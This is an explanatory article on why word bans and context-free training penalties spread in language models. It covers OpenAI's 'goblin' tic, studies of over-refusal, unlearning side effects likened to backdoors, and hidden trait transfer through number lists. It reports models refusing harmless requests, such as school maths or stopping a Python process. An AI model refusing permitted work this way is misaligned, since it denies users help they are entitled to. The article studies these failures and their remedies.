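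Training usually changes every layer of a model. For small steps, a similar formula applies, with the gradients of the two logits replacing the two representations. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves a related result for two simple statistical models, linear and logistic regression. When a developer removes an example by training against it, the damage to other predictions falls mainly on examples whose representations align with the removed one.

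### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a word habit that spread this way through a series of commercial models. The habit began with a reward rather than a penalty, but both change the model's shared weights.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

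The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

The system prompt explained only part of this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. Its researchers compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the signal tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word.

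OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but tracked how often the words appeared during training both with and without it. As mentions rose with the prompt present, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

That is roughly what a context-free bonus would produce. For a rare word, probability and odds are almost equal, so if its rate triples in two contexts, its logit rises by about log 3, or 1.1, in both. The word can still be far more common in one context, as "goblin" was, because it started from a higher rate there. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI counted mentions in finished samples rather than measuring token probabilities.

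Shared weights may not be the only cause. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained the creature words, the model wrote more answers like them, and some of these became examples for supervised fine-tuning (training on sample responses). A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI's figures don't separate the effect of this reuse from the direct effect of the reward. The same loop could spread a penalty. If a model stops using a word and developers train the next model on its answers, the new training data will contain fewer examples of the word in any of its meanings.

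The search also turned up other creature words. OpenAI classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A ban on all five words would have suppressed those legitimate uses too.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already started. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

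OpenAI instead added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reproduces the instruction, which appears twice and forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other animals or creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The exception makes this a context-aware rule, though a strict one. It allows Codex to answer a question about pigeons but probably not to make a harmless comparison with one, and the ban on other animals also covers frogs. Unlike a change to the weights, the instruction applies only where OpenAI puts it, and OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without it.

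OpenAI did not report whether any of these measures made the models less likely to use creature words in benign contexts. It also did not explain how the data filter treated legitimate uses of words such as "frog", or whether a model trained on the filtered data still writes about goblins as readily when a user asks about folklore. Testing the models on requests for fantasy stories and on wildlife questions would have measured this.

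### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Refusal training penalises helpful answers to harmful requests. A developer typically fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The refusal label applies to the whole request, including its harmless parts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Training can link refusal to both the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video.

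The researchers call such harmless cues refusal triggers. To extract these triggers, they asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request, removing only its harmful content. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet legally and securely. They then sent each rewritten request to GPT-4o as an ordinary request, and tried again if it refused.

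They also rewrote each trigger at three levels of distance from the original. Level 1 keeps every person, object and action but changes the wording. Level 2 may drop one of these elements, and level 3 may drop any number of them.

The next table shows how often two models refused these harmless requests. The first is a version of Llama 3 8B whose safety training others had removed. The second is Llama 2 7B, which the researchers trained with a variant of the method that puts a short agreeable opening before each refusal. The mixed training weighted refusals at 0.2 and helpful answers to ordinary requests at 0.8.

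| Model and request | Before training | Refusals only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3, level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |
| Llama 2, original trigger | 22.2% | 94.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 2, level 3 | 3.2% | 61.9% | 31.7% |

Training only on refusals made Llama 3 refuse nearly everything here, so we can learn little about triggers from that column. The mixed column is more informative, because Llama 3 refused less often as the requests became less like the training examples. It still refused almost half of the versions least like those examples.

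Xue and colleagues tested whether the model's internal representations followed the same pattern. They gave the Llama 2 model trained only on refusals harmless requests from Koala, a collection of everyday dialogue. They then compared the representation of each request's last token with those of the triggers, using cosine similarity averaged over the layers from the fifteenth onward. The requests the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were, whether the comparison used the 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest triggers. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the rewriting experiment and with the prediction from the shared-weights calculation.

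To fix this, the researchers turned the triggers into 248 harmless training requests with helpful answers. They used these in place of about 22,000 general examples from the Alpaca collection. The next table gives the results for Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With trigger-matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
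| Database queries refused (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Safe but suspicious-looking requests refused (Hard-1K) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples removed much of the over-refusal with about one-ninetieth of the data. On all five benchmarks of harmless requests, Xue and colleagues' results show that this model still refused more often than it had before training, although they write that their method brought refusal below that level. The model also answered more harmful requests than the one trained with Alpaca.

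Triggers can't fully explain the Alpaca results either. The researchers note that words like "inject", "drop" and "execute" are harmless in database code but sound risky elsewhere. School mathematics problems contain few such words, yet the model refused almost all of these problems. It had apparently learned to refuse in general, as well as in response to particular cues. The refusal counts come from phrase matching, but errors in the matching are unlikely to explain differences this large.

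### How much a single word can move refusal

Xue and colleagues rewrote whole requests, while the synonym experiment in *Which Words a Model Fears* changed one word at a time and lowered refusal of safe requests by up to 28 points. Zhang and colleagues also scored each word by how strongly it pushes a model towards refusal.

They first added a word associated with harm, such as "bomb", to the end of a prompt, and recorded the model's internal state just before it began its reply. They did the same with a neutral word, such as "garden". The difference between the two states pointed in much the same direction for most of the harm-associated words. A word's score is how far it moves the state in that direction.

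The researchers scored 71,583 words by how strongly each pushed Qwen3.5-4B towards refusal, using harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest. The order was very stable across prompts of this kind, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between two halves of the prompt set. It changed a good deal with harmless prompts that the model almost always answered, and the correlation between the two lists was 0.32. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of words on the first list but only 70% on the second. A word's push towards refusal therefore depends partly on the surrounding request.

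The scores did predict refusals. The model refused 20 new harmless prompts less than 1% of the time. Adding one of the ten top-scoring words from the second list to these prompts raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than adding a neutral word did. However, the added word could have changed how the model interpreted the request, since the model treated the word as part of the question in 98.6% of the refusals.

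Replacing a word avoids most of this problem. When the researchers used the scores to choose both the word to replace and its synonym, refusal of safe requests fell by 5 to 29 points, about as much as in the earlier synonym experiment.

These results don't show that safety training caused the sensitivity, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare the models before and after it. They also tested only in English and only on open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Xue and colleagues did make the before-and-after comparison, but on whole requests.

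Developers can also correct a model's habit of refusing harmless requests after training. In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this habit in attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They wrote pairs of requests with the same structure, one with a harmless target and one with a harmful target, and identified the heads that attended much more strongly to the harmless target. They concluded that these heads wrongly link harmless targets to refusal.

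Their method doesn't change the model's weights. When the model's first token looks like the start of a refusal, the software reduces the influence of the selected heads. It also runs the original model with a strict safety prompt and mixes the two sets of logits, so that the model still refuses harmful requests. In one example, Llama 3 8B refused to explain how to kill a Python process, but answered after the software intervened.

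On OR-Bench, the method raised the share of safe requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 34% to 87%. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 95% to 92%. Llama 3 8B answered 86% of safe requests, up from 59%, and refused 90% of harmful ones, down from 93%. General ability dropped slightly. For example, Qwen's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 80% to 77%.

### Unlearning that spoils unrelated answers

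Machine unlearning is further training that tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon, while leaving the rest intact. Developers use a "forget set" of texts containing the knowledge to remove and a "retain set" representing what the model should keep. Many methods penalize every token in the forget set, including ordinary words and terms with many innocent uses.

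In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested for the side effects by replacing one wrong answer in multiple-choice questions from MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2". This is the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, and it appears often in a widely used forget set on biological hazards. They left out questions that ask which answer does *not* apply, so the replacement never changed the right answer.

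If anything, the change should make a question easier, because the new option is usually absurd. The original model, Zephyr-7B, generally improved. After unlearning with a method called RMU, its accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% in college biology. A version of RMU designed to make the unlearning more robust did worse than random guessing in every category.

The researchers found a similar problem with questions about invented authors. Each question asked about two authors, one the model was meant to forget and one it was meant to remember. A model trained from scratch without the first author made up an answer about him and correctly named the second. One unlearned model refused the whole question, although it could answer the second half when asked it separately.

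*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the "SARS-CoV-2" test with nine methods. Three, including RMU, push the model's internal representation of the removed text towards random values. The other six train the model to prefer other outputs to the removed text. When the virus's name was among the answers, accuracy averaged 23.3% below the original model's for the first group and 43.3% below it for the second. Without the name, the unlearned models scored much better on the same questions.

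The researchers compare this to a backdoor, where an attacker trains a model to react to a hidden phrase. Unlearning trains the model to link tokens from the forget set with a scrambled internal state, so those tokens scramble the state even when they appear in a harmless question. In support of this account, pushing the representations further during unlearning lowered accuracy on the altered questions.

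All nine methods already had a safeguard that kept the model's outputs or internal representations close to the original model's on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. But Wikitext dates from 2016, and the virus got its name in 2020, so the text can't have contained "SARS-CoV-2", and the safeguard included no examples of the name in a harmless setting.

Unlearning can also impair harmless uses of everyday words. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) took keywords from removed texts and had a language model write harmless questions around them. For example, if harmful instructions contained the word "mix", a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. The researchers discarded questions that the removed texts could help answer. A language model then graded the replies from 1 to 10, with 1 usually meaning an incomplete or meaningless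 reply.

The table compares these grades with two general tests. LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD are unlearning methods that train directly against harmful answers. The researchers applied these three methods to Mistral 7B and RMU to Zephyr-7B.

| Method | Keyword questions graded 1 | Average grade on keyword questions | Average grade on general conversation (MT-Bench) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
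| LLMU | 0% → 38.5% | 7.3 → 3.5 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| GAKL | 0% → 75.2% | 7.3 → 2.3 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 0% → 31.7% | 7.3 → 3.7 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 0% → 45.7% | 7.8 → 4.5 | 7.3 → 7.0 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the damage. Some of the damage was general, since the first three methods also lowered grades on ordinary conversation. The clearest evidence that the damage was concentrated near the removed material comes from RMU, which lowered grades by 43% on the keyword questions but only 4% in conversation. For example, the RMU model could no longer coherently answer a question about how virology relates to other sciences.

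The researchers also trained a separate model to search for harmless questions, on any topic, that the unlearned models would answer badly. In the resulting sets, between 82.3% and 98.7% of the answers got the lowest grade. Because the search selected for failure, these figures show that such questions exist, but not how often a user would ask one. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that process images, where the damage can also depend on how a picture and a question combine.

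*PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that the damage shrinks with distance from the removed text but does not disappear. The best predictors of damage were comparisons, made before training, of the removed text and the test text by their representations, vocabulary and length. Properties of the removed text alone predicted it less well.

### What limits the spread

Harmless examples that contain the same words are the most direct remedy, because they tell the model where the penalty should stop. In the output-layer example, suppose training must lower the logit of "kill" by 4 in the threat and leave it unchanged in the instruction. If both representations have length 1 and a cosine similarity of ρ, the smallest change to the word's weights that does this has length

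4 / √(1 − ρ²)

At a similarity of 0.6 the length is 5, a little more than the 4 needed without the second condition. At 0.95 it is 12.8, and at 1 no change can meet both conditions. Contrast examples therefore require little extra change to the weights when the model already represents the two contexts differently. When it barely distinguishes them, training has to alter the weights much more, which can shift the word's probability in contexts the examples don't cover.

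The harmless examples must be close to the harmful ones to be useful. When Xue and colleagues replaced their trigger-matched requests with the level 2 versions, which could drop one element, refusal of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. With the level 3 versions, the model refused 60.3%, slightly more than with Alpaca. However, it also answered more harmful requests with the trigger-matched examples (8.0%) than with the level 2 versions (3.5%).

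Wang and colleagues also tested contrast examples on their own. They replaced part of the general training data with safe but suspicious-looking requests from OR-Bench, keeping the total at 21,000 examples. The share of OR-Bench requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 76%. The training and test requests came from the same benchmark, so the improvement on other requests could be smaller. The comparison also gives no figure for harmful requests. Adding the attention-head method raised the share to 84%, slightly below the 87% it reached without the extra examples.

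A developer can also anchor the model to its original version by adding a loss that penalises changes in its predictions or internal representations. Final Token Preference Optimization does this, but only at the positions it penalises. An anchor protects a benign use only if the anchoring text contains that use or something the model represents similarly, which is why Wikitext did so little to protect "SARS-CoV-2".

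Dang and colleagues made the anchor broader by adding a little random noise to the original model's internal representation of the retained text, so that small disturbances, such as a stray token from the forget set, would affect the unlearned model less. This recovered an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for methods that scramble representations and 51.7% for the others, with almost no effect on ordinary questions. Recovery ranged from 18.5% to 91.4% across methods, and too much noise lowered accuracy again. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) keeps the anchor but trains more often on the retained examples closest to the removed ones, because those suffer most.

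Anchoring a model to its original predictions can bring back removed material if the questions used are too close to that material. Ko, Just and colleagues further trained a model that had stopped giving harmful answers, using the harmless questions it now failed. Ordinary training on good answers raised the average grade on the keyword questions from 3.5 to 7.5, but harmful answers returned for 10% of the removed requests. Anchoring on the same questions raised the grade to 7.2, and harmful answers returned for 90% of the removed requests.

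They then added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. This kept harmful answers at zero. The share of keyword questions with the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1% after the first round, rose to 65.2% after the second and fell to 27.6% after the third, although each round had 100 keyword questions in its retain set. A new search after each round also found new questions that the model failed. Protecting one set of harmless uses did not protect the rest, so a developer who adds contrast examples needs to test the penalised words on harmless questions that those examples don't include.

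## What does a word list miss, and when is it still the right tool?

A word list misses unwanted text that expresses the same idea without the listed words. A fair comparison with context-aware methods has to count these misses as well as the harmless uses that the list suppresses. Both errors are small when a string is almost always harmful and has no substitute, so a plain list is hard to improve on in those cases.

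### Toxic text without the listed words

*RealToxicityPrompts* measured in 2020 how much a word filter misses. GPT-2 wrote 25 short continuations for each of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The filter blocked the words on the list that Google had used for C4. The table shows the share of prompts for which Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
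|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| Adjusting internal activations (PPLM) | 49% | 17% |

PPLM's results in the last row look better than they should because it had fewer chances to fail. PPLM was so slow that the researchers generated only 10 continuations per prompt.

Counting the worst of 25 continuations also makes the word filter look less effective than it is on a single continuation. If every prompt carried the same risk, 88% would correspond to 8.1% of single continuations being toxic, and 81% to 6.4%, which is a fall of about a fifth. For non-toxic prompts, the fall would be about a seventh. This conversion is rough because real prompts differ in risk, but the filter clearly left most of the toxic text in place.

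The filter did poorly on a test that should have suited it, since Perspective gives high scores to swearwords. Some of the remaining high scores were probably false alarms, because Perspective also gives high scores to harmless mentions of identity. The rest came from insults and threats in words that were not on the list.

Welbl and colleagues tested a classifier that chose among finished outputs. It missed much less toxic text than a word list, though the test used a different model. With the classifier, 5% of non-toxic prompts and 31% of toxic ones still led to toxic text. A context-aware filter also did better than a blocklist on training data. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, a language model estimated how likely a harmful phrase was to follow each document, and the researchers removed documents with high estimates. Models trained on the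 remaining text had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on blocklist-filtered text.

### Banned words in another form

A model can also write a variant of the banned word. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) studied this in translation from English into Czech, where most words have many endings. The researchers translated each sentence once, banned the words that did not appear in a human translation, and translated the sentence again. In one version, they trained the model to read the banned words from a list after the source sentence.

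The next table shows how many banned words came back. BLEU, which measures overlap with the human translation, rises under the bans because the human translator did not use the banned words.

| Banned words given as | Same form returned | Any form returned | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100% | 96% | 30.9 |
| Exact forms | 9% | 34% | 38.5 |
| Stems | 22% | 39% | 36.9 |

With exact forms, the model avoided 91% of the banned strings, but another 25% of the banned words returned with a different ending. (The 96% in the first row should be 100%, which shows roughly how much error the word-matching software introduces.) Jon and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving the model stems instead, but more banned words survived in total. They consider the 
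result a partial success because the gap between the two columns fell from 25 points to 17, though it fell only because more banned words returned in their original form.

Other evasions were smaller. In one sentence, a quotation mark in front of a banned word changed how the tokeniser split it, so the word no longer matched the list. In another, the model wrote "diskuzi", an alternative spelling of the banned "diskusi". Sometimes the ban was a mistake. In a sentence about a two-thirds majority, the model used the Czech adjective for "two-thirds" despite the ban, and this improved the translation.

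A soft ban, which penalizes token scores during translation, can let banned words through and still make the translation worse. One test used an extreme list that banned every content word of the first translation. A penalty of 3 on the token that would complete a banned word still let 30% of these words through, while BLEU fell from 46.5 to 26.8.

### The balloon effect

A more recent study, *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026), followed unwanted output through a long series of bans. It built on an earlier finding that if a model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists can acquire the preference, although no list mentions owls. An obvious defence is to ban the tokens that carry the preference. Kim and Choi tested whether this removes the preference or moves it elsewhere, as squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

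The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, with 16 traits (eight rare animals and eight emotions). The models wrote in six formats that contain no words, such as three-digit numbers, punctuation and short lines of code. In the main tests, a system prompt gave the model its trait, such as a love of ravens, and a control model had a neutral prompt.

The first series of bans, the preference chain, stays within the format. The software finds the character that the model with the trait overuses most at a given position, compared with the control. It bans that character there, generates new lists and repeats the search until no character's overuse exceeds a noise threshold. A model told to love slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. After the software banned that, the model overused 3 as the third digit, and after a second ban, it overused 8 as the third digit.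 The chain then ended.

Of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, 131 had an overused character to ban. Banning it brought out a new overused character in 102 of those 131, or 78%. This never happened in 24 comparisons between neutral prompts.

The softmax explains only part of the replacements. At a fixed prefix, a hard ban leaves the odds between any two permitted tokens unchanged. Spreading the banned character's share proportionally over the others would account for 56% of the size of the later replacements in numbers, but only 12% to 13% in hexadecimal and DNA-like strings. The rest arises as the text grows, because a different character creates a different prefix and the trait still influences what the model writes next. When the researchers applied identical bans to all eight animal traits in Qwen, the right animal could still be identified from the output in 45 of 48 cases,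 compared with 6 by chance.

In the second series, the name chain, the researchers first banned the format's entire vocabulary, such as every digit in a list of numbers. This left the model no correct way to continue, and in 240 of 384 cases it wrote the name of its trait instead. These cases included both prompted models and models fine-tuned to have a trait. The researchers next banned the name, and then its first three letters.

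The model told to love snails wrote "Snail" in 1.9% of list items before the name was banned. After that ban, longer fragments such as "snai" made up 2.6% of items. After the next ban, invented or unrelated words that began with "sn", such as "snill" and "snip", made up 2.4%. Across the animals, fragments usually replaced most of the lost uses of the name, and between 67% and 91% of that excess survived as two-letter beginnings. Words of related meaning took up at most 2%.

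The snail example also shows how blocking evasions suppresses more innocent words. To block the last evasion, a developer would have to ban every word that begins with "sn", including "snow" and "snack".

### Where the bans worked

Bans were more effective on models that had learned the trait through fine-tuning. These models did not overuse any character beyond the threshold in any of 144 cases, but most of them wrote the animal's or emotion's name once the format's vocabulary was unavailable. After the name was banned, they overused words that began with the same fragment. A model that preferred quolls, for example, wrote "quinoa" and "queso". When Kim and Choi banned the fragment too, this overuse stopped. The model that preferred warblers then wrote items such as "moon" and "error", with no measurable sign of its trait.

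The difference arose because the prompted model represented the animal as a concept, including its size and speed, which affected many choices at once, while fine-tuning mainly raised the probability of one name fragment. That probability rose nearly everywhere, even in a sentence about the capital of France. The size of the rise varied, but it resembled a context-free bonus, so a context-free ban could cancel it.

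The researchers also trained two student models, one on number lists from a teacher that favored ravens and the other on lists from a teacher that favored snails. They measured transfer by how far the students' preferences for the animals diverged. Banning four overused characters left 64% of the transfer, and banning fourteen left 26%, although the teachers' character frequencies still differed 81% as much as before.

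This complicates the study's main argument that bans cannot stop a prompted trait and that a better defence acts inside the model. Replacing the output of a few attention heads with the neutral model's reduced transfer by 46% to 52%, while the wider ban reduced it by 74%. The uncertainty is too large to say that the ban works better, but these results do not show that it works worse.

The transfer was small to begin with, equivalent to changing the odds of naming one animal over the other by about 2% to 4% in the main runs. The student tests covered only one pair of animals, one format and one model. The full-vocabulary ban makes the requested task impossible, so it is a stress test of where a trait can go and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary banned-word list would fail. A user's instruction to write something hostile may resemble the prompted traits, and a stock phrase learned in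 training may resemble the fine-tuned ones, but the researchers tested neither.

### What lists do well

Despite these failures, a list is still useful because looking up a string takes almost no computing time, whereas context-aware methods can be very slow. In the 2020 tests, PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone. Newer methods have narrowed that difference, and a long list can also be slow if the software has to back up and rewrite text. A short list of rare strings avoids both delays.

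Anyone can also read a list, question an entry and remove it. C4's word list was public, so outside researchers could rebuild the collection without the filter and measure what had been lost. A classifier has no entries to read, so even if its developer publishes the model and its threshold, outsiders have to test it on many examples to find out what it removes.

A word list treats the same string the same way every time, and a developer can tell users exactly which strings are unavailable. Its effect on the rest of the text is harder to predict, as the evasions show.

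### A leaked key

A model might memorise an access key of 32 random letters and digits from its training data. About 10⁵⁷ such strings exist, so the key will practically never occur by accident. Suppose the model would write the key 1,000 times, and 999 of these would expose it to someone who should not have it. In the one benign case, the key's owner might be checking a configuration file.

If the odds are 999 to 1 that a use is a leak rather than the owner's, a ban is better unless blocking the owner once does more than 999 times as much damage as one leak.

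| Method, for the key | Leaks | Benign uses lost |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 999 | 0 |
| Exact ban | 0 | 1 |
| Judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity | About 100 | 0.05 |

Nine in ten uses of "kill" were benign, and the same judge made far fewer mistakes there than a ban on the word. Here, recognising benign uses barely helps, and each missed leak is serious.

A key also has no synonyms, so the model cannot paraphrase it the way it can replace "kill" with "hurt". The model can still write the key backwards, put spaces between the characters or convert it to another encoding. The software can catch common variants by removing spaces and decoding the text before it searches, but it cannot catch every variant.

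A processor that blocks only the last token of a banned sequence lets the model write everything before it. If that token covers two letters or digits, a thief has only 62², or 3,844, combinations to try. The software should hold back text until it has checked for the whole key, and discard all of it if it finds one. Cancelling the key, where possible, is safer still because it also makes any undetected copy useless.

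### A list in front of a classifier

For words with many benign uses, a list can select texts for a classifier to check. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this combination to keep a language model from learning about biological threats. The paper focuses on models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can remove a penalty from the software or train the model to stop refusing, but it is harder to restore knowledge the model never acquired.

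The filter works in three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B extracts technical terms from 15,231 papers on threat-related topics and checks each term a second time. The researchers keep a term only if those papers account for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers. This produces a list of 6,178 terms.
2. Software searches every training document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training data.
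3. A small classifier, ModernBERT, reads the remaining documents in chunks. It rejects a document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Training had a long main phase and a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The strong filter used only the list in both phases, so it removed every flagged document. The weak filter added the classifier only in the final phase.

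| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main phase | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, final phase | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

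Random guessing would score 25% on the biology questions. Both filters removed much of the knowledge, and neither was clearly better. The list alone did slightly better when the prompt omitted the answer options, and the list plus the classifier did slightly better when the prompt included them. The classifier mainly helped by keeping nearly half of the final-phase documents that the list alone would have removed.

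Its effect on general ability is less certain. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. But the unfiltered model scored 51.9% on LAMBADA in another evaluation by the same researchers, so much of the rise may be noise. MMLU scores fell 1.7 points with the list alone and 0.1 with the combination. Using the classifier in both phases gave results between the two, with 43.9% on MMLU and an average of 57.4%.

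General tests are also a poor measure of what a model loses when the harmless text most at risk is filtered out. Only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are close to the filtered topics, so a loss in ordinary biology would barely change the overall score. The list includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", and two of them are enough to flag a page of health advice. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways standard benchmarks do not detect.

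The weak filter's classifier rejected a document at a score of only 0.0105. In a more lenient version, with a threshold of 0.5 in both phases, the list and classifier together removed 0.94% of documents in the main phase and 2.02% in the final one. In the main phase, the classifier rated about nine in ten of the documents the list had flagged as more likely harmless than not, which suggests that most of them were harmless.

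The list's own misses are harder to count. In labelled tests it caught 98% of the threat-related documents, and between 44% and 58% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. But the web pages in those tests were all ones the list had already flagged, so the 98% doesn't measure how many dangerous web pages avoided the listed terms. Those pages never reached the classifier either.

The whole process, including building the list and training the classifier, took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. It took so little because a simple search using the list was enough to settle more than 90% of documents. Without the list, the classifier would have had to read about 12 times as many documents in the main phase.

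The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on threat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt. The approach may not extend to toxicity, since a model can learn to be rude from almost any collection of text. The researchers cite other studies in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents.

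### A list as an instruction

A developer can also put the list in the prompt and make an exception for relevant uses, as OpenAI did when it told Codex not to mention goblins. The model then judges the context, so the developer doesn't need a separate classifier. But the list adds tokens to every request. At an average of four tokens per term, the 6,178 biology terms would add about 25,000.

Compliance ranged from 72% to 97% in the Taboo experiment of Candussio and colleagues. The model with the best result reasoned first and never used a forbidden word in its exact form. Its few violations were related forms, although the prompt had ruled out words with the same root. The Czech translation model also used related forms of the words on its list, even after training on such lists.

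These figures measure only under-suppression, because neither test included an exception. A strict exception like the one for Codex probably increases over-suppression, because when it is unclear whether a pigeon is "unambiguously relevant", the model can comply by leaving it out.

An instruction to avoid a word can be combined with a string check. The instruction gives the model a chance to plan a sentence without the word, which a ban on the next token does not. The check catches exact matches that the model still produces. But a hard check also blocks any uses the instruction allowed as exceptions, so it suits only entries that should never appear.

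### Errors, cost and audit

| Method | Benign uses lost | Unwanted text missed | Cost | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List with a hard ban | Every use of a listed word | Other words, related forms and new spellings | Very low for a short list | High: anyone can read the entries |
| Classifier | Uses it misjudges, often in dialects or near identity terms | Harmful text it misjudges | One extra model has to read every text | Low: outsiders need many labelled tests |
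| List, then classifier | Only flagged uses that the classifier misjudges | Everything the list misses, plus the classifier's own misses | Low if the list flags few texts | Medium: only the first step is readable |
| Instruction with an exception | Depends on how the model applies the exception | 3% to 28% of Taboo descriptions broke the rules, with no exception allowed | Extra tokens in every prompt | Medium: the rule is readable, but its effect needs testing |

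How a word list and a classifier are combined determines which error they reduce. Removing a text only when both flag it spares more benign uses, but catches nothing that the list misses. Removing a text when either flags it catches more harmful text, but also removes every benign use that either would remove alone.

A developer can treat entries differently. A leaked key can have a hard ban, while a match on "kill" sends the text to a classifier. A stock phrase such as "voice barely above a whisper" can have a soft ban, because an occasional appearance does little harm. Storing the treatment beside each entry keeps the list readable and lets the developer change the rule for "kill" without weakening the one for the key.
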